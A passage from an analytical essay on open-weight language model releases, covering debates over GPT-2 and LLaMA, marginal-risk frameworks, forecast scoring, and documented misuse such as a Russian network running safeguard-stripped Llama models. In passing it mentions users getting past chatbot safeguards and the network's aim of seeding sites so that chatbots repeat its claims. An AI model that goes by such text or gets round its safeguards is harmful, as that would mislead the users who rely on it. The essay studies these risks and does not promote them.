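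OpenAI did sell access, and its business was growing quickly. VentureBeat asked in *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025) why such a company would release models that earned it nothing. In February 2025 Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. The release could also help the business. OpenAI described gpt-oss as a complement to its paid models, and customers who started with the free models might later buy the paid ones.

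These interests do not make the arguments wrong, since researchers can learn just as much from a model that a company released out of self-interest. The interests matter more for forecasts that depend on what the company does next. Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama would take the lead, for instance, assumed that Meta would keep paying for larger models and publishing their weights, which it was likely to do only while that suited its business.

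## The view that a single release changes little

Some people doubt that releasing or withholding a single model matters much, although those who wanted developers to withhold their models and those who wanted the weights published mostly agreed that it did. Some doubters argue that criminals and propagandists are held back by something other than the lack of a good model, and others that another group will soon build an equivalent model anyway. Either argument can hold without the other, since a model might be useless to fraudsters even if nobody could copy it, or dangerous even if ten companies were about to publish one like it.

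### Narayanan and Kapoor on the LLaMA leak

In March 2023, days after LLaMA leaked, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the first argument in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that LLaMA was the most capable language model available to the public, and that many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. But they pointed out that slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and that warnings of a wave of malicious use weren't new. They knew of no documented case of such use outside a research study.

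Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious users had escaped notice, because other kinds of misuse had been discovered easily. Students had cheated on homework, people had flooded a science fiction magazine with machine-written submissions, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. One university had sent a machine-written message of condolence after a shooting.

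They called such cases non-malicious because the people responsible wanted to save time or money, not to harm anyone. This kind of misuse doesn't require an open model. OpenAI can try to train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation, but it can't stop students from asking for essays. Withholding LLaMA would therefore have prevented little of the misuse documented by then.

To explain why malicious use was so rare, they considered what limits it. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies is not what holds back influence operations (covert, organised efforts to sway public opinion). They thought spam might be similar, and cited the researcher Cormac Herley's well-known argument about why fraudsters send such obviously dubious emails. Sending a million messages is cheap, but persuading each person who answers takes a lot of work, and most of them drop out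 when the fraudster asks for money. Fraudsters therefore use a clumsy story, such as one about a Nigerian prince, to put off almost everyone except the gullible.

Suppose a polished email brings 1,000 replies, the fraudster spends $20 of labour on each, and 10 of the people who replied eventually pay him $1,000 each. He spends $20,000 to collect $10,000. A clumsy email that brings only 100 replies, 8 of them from people who will pay, costs him $2,000 and earns $8,000. If a language model only polished his emails, he would lose money by using it.

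Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they could be wrong and proposed a test. They said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still "conspicuously absent" a few months after the LLaMA leak. Few of those who forecast harm had given even a rough date. But Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how many reports would show that they were wrong, or how anyone could tell whether a criminal had used LLaMA or ChatGPT.

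They took no position on whether developers should publish weights. They complained that companies with closed models had a commercial interest in warning of misuse, and said nobody should accept such warnings without evidence. They also wanted those companies to publish audits of how people abused their services.

### Misuse that nobody reports

The test works only if somebody notices the misuse. Matt Salganik, a colleague of the two authors, compared the problem to a wildlife survey, in which biologists give extra weight to species that are hard to spot. Malicious users might also be harder to spot than cheating students. AI as Normal Technology, the two authors' newsletter, called this possible but implausible. Programs that detect machine-written text often misjudge a single message, but estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written is much easier. Evading detection might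 also cost more than writing the text by hand.

This is sound statistics if the detector's error rates are known. Suppose the detector in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 5% of human posts, also catches 25% of machine-written ones. If a model wrote a tenth of a million posts, the detector would flag 70,000, made up of 45,000 human posts and 25,000 machine-written ones. An analyst could work out the 10% share from the total number of flags, without knowing which posts were machine-written. But if propagandists altered their model so that the detector caught only 10% of its posts, the detector would flag 55,000, and the analyst would put the share at 2.5%. Open weights make such alterations easier. The analyst would also not know how many of the machine-written posts were malicious.

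Two later papers by the authors, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, weaken their reply. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (June 2023) noted that OpenAI's detector missed about three-quarters of machine-written text. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) described a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. It added that a leading database of AI incidents draws on news reports, which cover a biased selection of what happens. The authors' 2023 test had relied on such reports.

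### Fraud by conversation

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves also raised a serious objection. A personalised conversation can persuade people much better than a single message sent to everyone, and the two thought this ability was "probably the biggest threat" from language models for both disinformation and fraud.

A month later, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) centred their forecast on this in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They accepted Herley's explanation of clumsy emails but drew the opposite conclusion from it. If the labour of persuading victims limits fraud, a model that can do that labour removes the limit. Romance and investment scams take weeks or months of friendly messages, and Schneier and Raghavan expected one person with a laptop to run hundreds or thousands of them at once, in any language.

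In the earlier example, suppose a model cuts the cost of handling each reply from $20 to 50 cents. The polished email now earns $9,500 after costs, and the clumsy one earns $7,950. The fraudster no longer needs to screen out sceptical people, so he also has a reason to write better emails.

Herley's reasoning never applied to every kind of fraud. A thief who collects passwords through a fake bank notice spends almost nothing on each victim, so he wants the notice to look real. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) reported that chatbots were helping scammers who don't speak English write error-free messages that closely imitated trusted senders. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* described research that used language models to automate the whole phishing process, from collecting targets to improving the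 emails, and found that this cut costs by more than 95% with equal or better success.

These are good reasons to think that language models help fraudsters, but weaker reasons to think that the LLaMA leak did. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that users had got past the safeguards on ChatGPT and GPT-4 within minutes of their release, so a fraudster could have used a closed model. They also pointed out that developers had quickly adapted LLaMA to run on powerful laptops. The leak might still have helped the largest fraud operations, because the company running a closed model might notice thousands of similar conversations from one account.

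### Reaching the audience

In their June 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the bottleneck argument in terms of distribution. Getting a lie into people's social media feeds is much harder than inventing it, and a language model doesn't make that easier. They gave the example of a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The hoaxer had used AI, but an old photograph of a bombing could have worked as well. He succeeded because his Twitter account had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation's, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated the claim. Their summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, published on AI as Normal Technology, described the effect of AI on disinformation as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

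They applied the same reasoning to phishing. Email providers check the sender, links and attachments as well as the wording, and browsers and operating systems add protection after someone clicks. Studies that count a click as a successful attack therefore exaggerate the effect of better writing.

A cost reduction can still matter. If a propaganda group spends a tenth of its budget on writing and a model does that work for free, the group can spend about 11% more on accounts and advertisements. This modest gain could be larger if models also help with distribution, a possibility that Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* raises. For example, a model might run accounts that chat with people for months to build a following before posting any propaganda.

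Narayanan and Kapoor made exceptions for fake sexual images of real people and for cloned voices, because a single fake can do great harm without reaching a wide audience. Both men also worked on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which found in 2024 that open models added considerable risk for sexual images, but that evidence of added risk was weak for several other kinds of misuse. The paper acknowledged that its method left out "unknown unknowns", or risks nobody had yet thought of. LLaMA produced only text, so these exceptions don't directly contradict what the two men wrote about the leak, but they do mean that the bottleneck argument needs separate evidence for each kind of harm.

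By 2025 the two authors had turned the argument into a general policy. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so they wanted the main defences to be in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they preferred controls on dangerous materials and equipment. But they listed the release of an open-weight model among the "shocks" that could suddenly spread a capability, so they did not think every release was harmless.

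### Others will build it

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, made the second argument while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They had built their own version with 1.5 billion parameters and published the weights. They reasoned that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being difficult to copy and requiring specialist knowledge. Yet two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had reproduced many of its results. They adapted the published code of another text generator, Grover, and gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, much as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate before he allowed for mistakes.

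They concluded that an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same. They also thought large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so they presented their release as a first step towards defending against misuse.

The students showed that other people could build the model, but not that anyone else would have built it and published the weights. If a group keeps its copy private, only that group can use it. Once the students had published theirs, a spammer who could never have trained a model could download one. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the episode as a warning that a skilled attacker could have copied GPT-2 before defenders were ready. On that reading, the ease of copying is a reason to prepare sooner, whether or not OpenAI publishes.

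Meta made a similar argument in November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters) had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was "irrelevant". It said that China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*).

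William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, also doubted that anyone could keep China out, because its best scientists worked closely with American ones. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, disagreed and called for export controls to stop China from getting American AI.

Meta's reply is fairly persuasive about a government with its own AI industry, but much less so about a small criminal group that depends on what others publish. The reply also applies only to an "outdated" model, and a model is not outdated on the day of its release. In the same week, Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, wrote that Llama would support American security and help establish American standards for open AI around the world. Meta could consistently hold that its newest models mattered and an old one didn't, but then its reply would not justify releasing the newest ones.

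The argument is strongest when a new model only matches what people can already download. LLaMA was the most capable public model when it leaked, so at first there was no equivalent elsewhere. By 2026 people had more alternatives. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July, and according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models from early that year. After that, withholding a similarly capable model would have kept little from anyone with enough computing power to run K3.

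If the argument is right, developers also deserve less credit for the benefits of a release. If someone else would have offered researchers an equivalent model a few months later, the release only gave them access that much sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this argument in May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had asked whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and concluded that its dangers might justify extraordinary government controls. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. They thought restrictions could gain only those months, so governments should concentrate on strengthening schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended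 targets.

They also conceded that restricting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run" and that testing before release could give defenders more time. OpenAI had given much the same reason for delaying GPT-2. The remaining disagreement is about how much defenders can do in a few months. A software company might fix its most serious flaws in that time, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff probably could not.

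### Many small releases

Both arguments apply to one release at a time. Suppose ten developers publish similar models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that withholding its model would have made no difference, because nine others were available. Yet together they have given everyone a capability that only those ten companies had before. The argument may excuse each developer, but it is not a reason to oppose a law or agreement that would bind all ten.

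The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that the effects can also build up over time. If each new model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, the tenth is about 63% more useful than the best model available at the start. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against models already available. It calls this standard "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable safety evaluations. The next developer to make such a comparison could count those models as part of the existing risk.

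## How a release forecast can be scored

A year after a release, a critic who warned of fraud and a sceptic who expected little change can often both find evidence that they were right, because some fraudsters will have used the model but most fraud will still work as it did before. Scoring these forecasts means splitting each into separate claims and working out what would have happened without the release.

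### Four parts of a forecast

A full prediction about a release includes an event, its size, its date and its cause, and each part needs its own grade. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in January, when 10,000 people a month are losing money to phishing. A critic predicts that criminals will use the model to write phishing emails, and that this will double the number of victims by the end of June.

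| Part | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Criminals use the model for phishing | Police caught a gang that had used it | Right |
| Size | Victims double to 20,000 a month | Victims rose to 11,000 a month | Wrong |
| Date | By the end of June | The gang started, and the number of victims rose, the following March | Wrong |
| Cause | The release | A stolen list of email addresses accounted for nearly all of the rise | Wrong |

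The critic could cite the arrests to prove she was right, and her opponents could cite the number of victims to prove her wrong.

The event is usually the easiest part to get right. When millions of people can download a model, somebody will probably misuse it, so a forecaster who names only an event is very unlikely to be wrong. Most of the warnings about GPT-2 and LLaMA gave no figure and no date. The fair grade for a missing part is "no forecast", so a critic who gave no figure gets neither credit nor blame for how much misuse follows.

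### Forecasts without probabilities

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to average below 0.25 to show any skill.

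Most of the well-known forecasts about releases do not include a probability. Blumenthal and Hawley, for example, found misuse of LLaMA "easy to imagine". If the misuse never came, a grader who took that phrase to mean 10% would give them a score of 0.01, and one who took it to mean 70% would give them 0.49. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were sceptics, proposed a test after the LLaMA leak in their post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they did not give a probability either.

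Stated probabilities would help only if each person had made many forecasts. Someone who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, so a single miss is little evidence about their judgement. With only a handful of famous releases and no stated probabilities, a reader can at best grade each part of a forecast in words.

### The outcome without the release

The effect of a release is the outcome with the release minus the outcome without it. Researchers call the second outcome the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because the developer published the model.

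In the phishing example, the number of monthly victims rose by 1,000 to 11,000 after the release. If the stolen addresses alone would have raised it by 950, the release added 50 victims a month. The release could also have reduced the number of victims, even though the total rose. If email providers had used the model to improve their filters, and there would have been 11,200 victims a month without the release, it would have spared 200 people a month.

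The effect also depends on what other developers would have done. If another company would have published an equally useful model three months later, the release caused 150 extra victims, or 50 a month for three months, even if criminals keep using the model for years.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate a counterfactual. Researchers first estimate every number in an attack scenario as if nobody had language models, using incident reports, case studies and the historical frequency of similar events. An expert in the field reviews the scenario, and the researchers then estimate how much risk language models add to it. The method suits fraud much better than an engineered pandemic, because only fraud has a long record to draw on.

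Researchers can also run an experiment in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of this kind on hacking and on weapons of mass destruction typically compare the model with internet searches. These studies measure how much a model helps people who attempt the task, but they don't estimate how many people will.

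### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues turned the idea of a counterfactual into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They based it on threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to plan defences. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
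2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models, web searches or some other stated alternative.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added harm, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

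The paper applies the procedure to tools that search software for security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for this long before language models. When shown a piece of code with a known flaw, ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both identified it, so an attacker gained little from having the open model. Defenders could also run the same tools on their own software and repair the flaws they found. The paper therefore rates the marginal risk as low, assuming that defenders continue to have better access to such tools than attackers. This rating applies to the models of early 2024, and the paper says marginal risk is likely to change as models improve.

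The same steps explain why they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned open model let unskilled people make them of a particular person. The models could run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody could realistically stop their spread.

The paper then checked seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of phishing explained how an unskilled fraudster could leave the writing to a model, but it included little about whether email services' protections would stop the messages. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation calculated what propagandists would save on writing but left out the cost of running accounts and distributing the material. Gopal and colleagues' study of engineered viruses did not compare the model's help with what people could already find online.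 Seger and colleagues warned that open models could help people write malware but offered no evidence that any had done so. Only the study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues was complete.

An incomplete study can still reach the right conclusion. The paper claimed only that these six studies, on their own, did not show that open models had added to the risk. The studies did not show that open models were safe either. In July 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, and too little to rule out ever restricting them. Two years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

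The framework is hard to use for deciding on a release because the best evidence about step 4 comes from what people do with the weights afterward, when it is too late to withhold them. A regulator that demands such evidence before restricting a model will nearly always let the release go ahead. NTIA accepted this, arguing that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether the ban was wise. That argument is reasonable for spam, but much less so for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

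The framework also covers only harm. The authors acknowledged that it cannot weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. For promises about research or competition, a grader can still compare the outcomes with and without the release, but has to find other evidence.

### A baseline that rises with every release

An analyst has to choose a baseline to compare a release against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used.

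Judging a release against the models already available can give the opposite result from judging it against a fixed ceiling. Suppose criminals with the tools of 2023 would carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each of the next ten releases adds 4. If each release may add up to 5 attacks compared with the models already available, all ten developers may publish, and the total reaches 140. Under a fixed ceiling of 120, only the first five may publish.

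For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said companies or regulators should set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) remark in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that an airline could hardly ask a regulator to relax that limit because a competitor had killed more passengers. They found that at least six AI companies nevertheless referred to competitors' models in their safety policies, in some cases as a possible reason to lower their own protections.

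Fixed limits have drawbacks too. Williams and colleagues grant that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and data on them is limited. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose competitors publish with weaker safeguards. But it also warns that a moving standard may allow "risk creep". The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can make each increase in risk look acceptable by moving at the same pace in smaller steps.

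These disagreements affect how to grade assurances as well as warnings. A developer who says a release adds little danger and a critic who says open models are becoming more dangerous can both be right if the developer is comparing the model with last month's releases and the critic is comparing it with the tools of 2023.

### Several releases at once

When models are released within weeks of one another, as gpt-oss and its Chinese competitors were, it will rarely be possible to separate their effects using statistics on fraud or research output. Even with perfect data, anyone scoring a forecast would still have to decide how to divide responsibility among the models.

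A reader's reply to the LessWrong post gives an extreme example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. At least one of them succeeds 99.2% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.28%. The risk would be 72% with one developer and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points, although it behaves exactly like the others. How much each developer seems to contribute depends on which of the others are assumed to be present already.

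Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some countries still hold every owner liable. Someone grading forecasts could likewise estimate the combined effect of a group of releases and list each release as a contributor. That would support a critic who had warned about open models in general, but it would not show that a forecast about one particular model was right about the cause.

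A new release may add risk even when a similar model already exists. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for there to be no added risk when a company considers lowering its safeguards. Criminals would have to know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely, because using models with different strengths together can cause more harm than using either alone.

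### What silence shows

How far a lack of reported misuse should change anyone's mind depends on how often real misuse comes to light.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that before a release a wave of misuse seems 50% likely. If a wave comes, there is a 60% chance that somebody documents it publicly. If no wave comes, there is still a 5% chance of a false report. Out of 1,000 such releases, the results would on average be:

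| | Somebody reports a wave | Nobody does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wave happened | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| No wave happened | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Nobody reports a wave after 675 of the releases, although one occurred after 200 of them. The lack of a report therefore lowers the probability of a wave from 50% to about 30%, whereas a report would raise it to about 92%. The lack of a report is a good reason to worry less, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued it would be for LLaMA, but it is far from proof that no wave occurred.

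If a second year without reports were independent of the first, it would lower the probability again, to about 15%. But if there were no reports in either year because nobody was looking, the second year would barely change the probability.

Discovery is also less likely for open models, because their developers cannot monitor users. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that companies specialising in hosting open models know which models their customers use, so they could help with monitoring, but a criminal can avoid these companies. If the chance that somebody documents a wave falls from 60% to 20%, a lack of reports lowers the probability of a wave only from 50% to about 46%.

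Counting known cases makes closed models look worse than open ones. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model and 100 use an open one. If the closed model's provider catches 40 of the criminals using it and outsiders discover 5 of those using the open model, the published record will show eight times as much misuse of the closed model, even though the true amounts are equal. It would also be a mistake to assume that all undetected misuse involves open models. Cases found on closed services show that criminals want this kind of help, which makes it more plausible that some get it from open models, but they do not show how many.

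Providers of closed models also miss some misuse, because a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the programmer or a thief. When police or journalists discover an attack, they may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found advertisements on criminal websites for tools that supposedly found software flaws automatically, but could not tell whether the tools relied on open models. Developers can put identifying patterns into an open model's weights to help trace it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making these patterns survive later modifications as an unsolved problem.

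### Warnings that change the outcome

People who hear a warning may prevent what it predicts. Suppose a researcher warns in March that criminals will use a new model to flood a shopping site with fake reviews. The site starts verifying its reviewers in April, and the fake reviews never appear. Her forecast was wrong, but it may have been more useful than one that came true. OpenAI hoped its warning about GPT-2 would lead people to prepare in this way.

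Step 5 of the marginal-risk framework partly deals with this by requiring the analyst to consider how defences will change. But anyone can still excuse a failed warning afterwards by saying that people acted on it. The excuse is believable if the shopping site can show that it acted because of the warning and fake reviews flooded similar sites that took no action. If those sites had no trouble either, the researcher was wrong.

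She could have avoided the dispute by making her forecast conditional, for example by predicting that fake reviews would double by December unless sites verified their reviewers. If all the sites did so, her forecast would be void and would not count for or against her.

Optimistic forecasts can help bring about what they predict. When the head of a large company announces that most developers will soon use open models, some developers may switch because they expect others to. The forecast could then be right about the event but omit one of its causes, the announcement itself.

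### Choosing forecasts with hindsight

Anyone grading old forecasts already knows the outcomes and can choose which forecasts to quote. Suppose 40 commentators each answer two yes-or-no questions about a release by tossing a coin. About ten will get both right, and an article that quoted only those ten would make them look like experts. About as many will get both wrong, and quoting only them would make the whole field look foolish.

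A fairer method is to collect forecasts before looking at any results, using documents published around the time of the release and including forecasts that little would happen. The collection will still be uneven, since reporters are more likely to quote someone who expects a flood of spam than someone who expects slightly more of it.

Hindsight also affects how people read vague words. In 2019, OpenAI warned of misuse "at scale". A reader who knows that investigators have found 500 cases can decide whether that counts as "at scale" based on whether they want OpenAI to have been right. The grader should set a threshold before counting the cases and publish it so that others can object.

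## Whether the forecast misuse followed

People have since used language models for most of what critics of GPT-2 and LLaMA warned about, including fake news, phishing, fraud and malware. It is harder to say whether they used GPT-2 or LLaMA specifically, and how much harm they caused. The evidence for GPT-2 is unusually direct because OpenAI looked for misuse while still deciding whether to publish the full model.

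### Nine months of watching GPT-2

To look for misuse, OpenAI mostly watched public discussions. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it followed websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and treated public talk as an early sign of what people might be building in private.

Solaiman and colleagues found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few who announced plans to do so, but no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. They thought press coverage had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Some later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started writing the software. Programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, where malicious groups also organise, but Solaiman and colleagues thought turning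 such tools into a working operation would take time.

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This finding is fairly good evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who are much harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Would-be spammers also could not download the full model for most of the nine-month staged release.

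OpenAI's research partners had the larger versions and tested what an attacker could do with them. Kreps and McCain had first used articles selected by a person. In a second experiment, they had a program filter the articles, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers in the second experiment rated the articles' credibility out of 10, giving the 355M version 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774M version scored 0.65 points higher than the 355M version, but the full model added only 0.19 more. OpenAI had already published the 774M version, so it took this small gain as a reason to publish the full model too.

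The credibility score combined ratings for clarity, accuracy and believability. Readers who noticed mistakes often excused them because the story seemed plausible, which suggests that a propagandist would not need flawless text. But the survey doesn't show whether a propagandist could find readers, since the researchers gave participants the text.

The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, one each on writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists. To check whether each version kept to its ideology, they compared the most distinctive words in each version's output and tested whether a program could sort the texts by ideology. The versions produced fairly consistent propaganda. The team showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but did not find any who had.

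OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. It considered this too low to rely on the detector alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and information about accounts, such as how quickly they post. Fine-tuning made detection harder. One of OpenAI's simpler detectors was only 76% accurate on text from a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, where guessing would have been right half the time.

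The Middlebury team found a partial way around this. Grover, the text generator that the Brown students later adapted, can also detect machine-written text. It missed most of the text from the fine-tuned models, but it almost never flagged human writing. Suppose it catches 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. An account with 500 machine-written posts would get about ten flags, while a person with 500 posts would have only a 5% chance of getting one. A propagandist who posts a lot from one account would therefore be fairly easy to spot this way, but spreading the same 500 posts over 500 accounts would make it much harder.

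### A Russian network that runs Llama

CopyCop, a Russian influence operation also known as Storm-1516, comes closest to the misuse OpenAI described in 2019, although it uses another company's model. It runs websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers, and tries to weaken support for Ukraine. The security company Recorded Future has followed it since 2024. The company's report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Moscow research centre and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

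By September 2025, they had found at least 200 new sites that year, including 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 aimed at Americans. They had already reported 94 sites targeting Germany's election, so they put the year's total at about 300.

Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop was probably writing many of its articles with Llama 3 models from which somebody had removed the safeguards. The evidence comes from several places:

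- At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune Western models, and he mentioned an "uncensored" Llama.
- A French television interview showed some of his code, which used Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.
- An article on one of the sites contained a stray note from the model, which gave January 2023 as the end of its knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has a cutoff of March 2023, and models often get this date slightly wrong.

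The company then named two popular uncensored versions of that model. It called their use likely in its summary, but in its detailed discussion it wrote only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them. The evidence that Dougan used some form of Llama is fairly strong, but the main evidence that he used either of those two versions is that many other people download them.

CopyCop was already using language models when Recorded Future first described the network in May 2024. The company says CopyCop has a new technique, running its own models, which lets it avoid relying on Western AI services. Dougan had complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and a closed service could also have cut him off. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU paid for his servers.

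CopyCop's use of Llama supports Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 argument that developers can control closed models more effectively than open ones. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids disinformation, but CopyCop had no account for Meta to close. The case is weaker evidence that Llama made the operation possible, since CopyCop had used language models before and could have chosen another open one.

Removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this hampered CopyCop. An "exclusive" about Russian plans to attack Ukraine ended with a generated note describing the article's tone as "objective and factual". Other articles were published with generated requests for clearer instructions still in them.

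The evidence on how many people CopyCop reaches is mixed. Of the 35 American sites, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news, probably to look established until the network needed them. Yet Recorded Future says the network's stories often reach levels three and four on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. At level three, a story circulates in several communities on several platforms, and at level four it has also reached the mainstream media. At least one CopyCop story has reached level five, which means celebrities or other prominent people repeated it.

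The stories that spread were mostly faked videos, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers promoted them. The network used Llama mainly to fill its websites with ordinary-looking news. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that finding an audience is harder than writing lies. But language models did make it cheaper for the network to expand. In 2025 it began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

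CopyCop may also write for AI models, an audience nobody mentioned in 2019. Dougan has said he wants to influence the answers these models give users, and Recorded Future warns that chatbots may treat many sites repeating one claim as independent confirmation. If this works, a site could do harm without any human readers. Targeting AI models appears to be one of the unanticipated uses that OpenAI had allowed for.

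### A military tool of uncertain use

Pomfret and Pang's discovery of ChatBIT, an intelligence tool, led Meta to call an old Llama model "irrelevant". They found it in a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and training.

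Nobody outside the project seems to know how well ChatBIT worked. Its makers wrote that it beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not say how they had measured this. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Her point was fair, although Meta had a reason to play the project down. That many records would teach a model some vocabulary and style, but probably few new skills. ChatBIT's makers also did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

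It is not certain which model the team used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. ChatBIT is an example of unwelcome use of the leaked model if the team used LLaMA, but not if it used Llama 2, which Meta had published deliberately.

Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company used Llama 2 for work on jamming enemy electronics, and another on the model's use in police intelligence. Together these papers show that people tied to China's security services were experimenting with Meta's models, but not that any operation went better as a result. The main warnings about LLaMA had concerned criminals and spammers, so ChatBIT is poor evidence for or against those warnings.

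### Models left open to the internet

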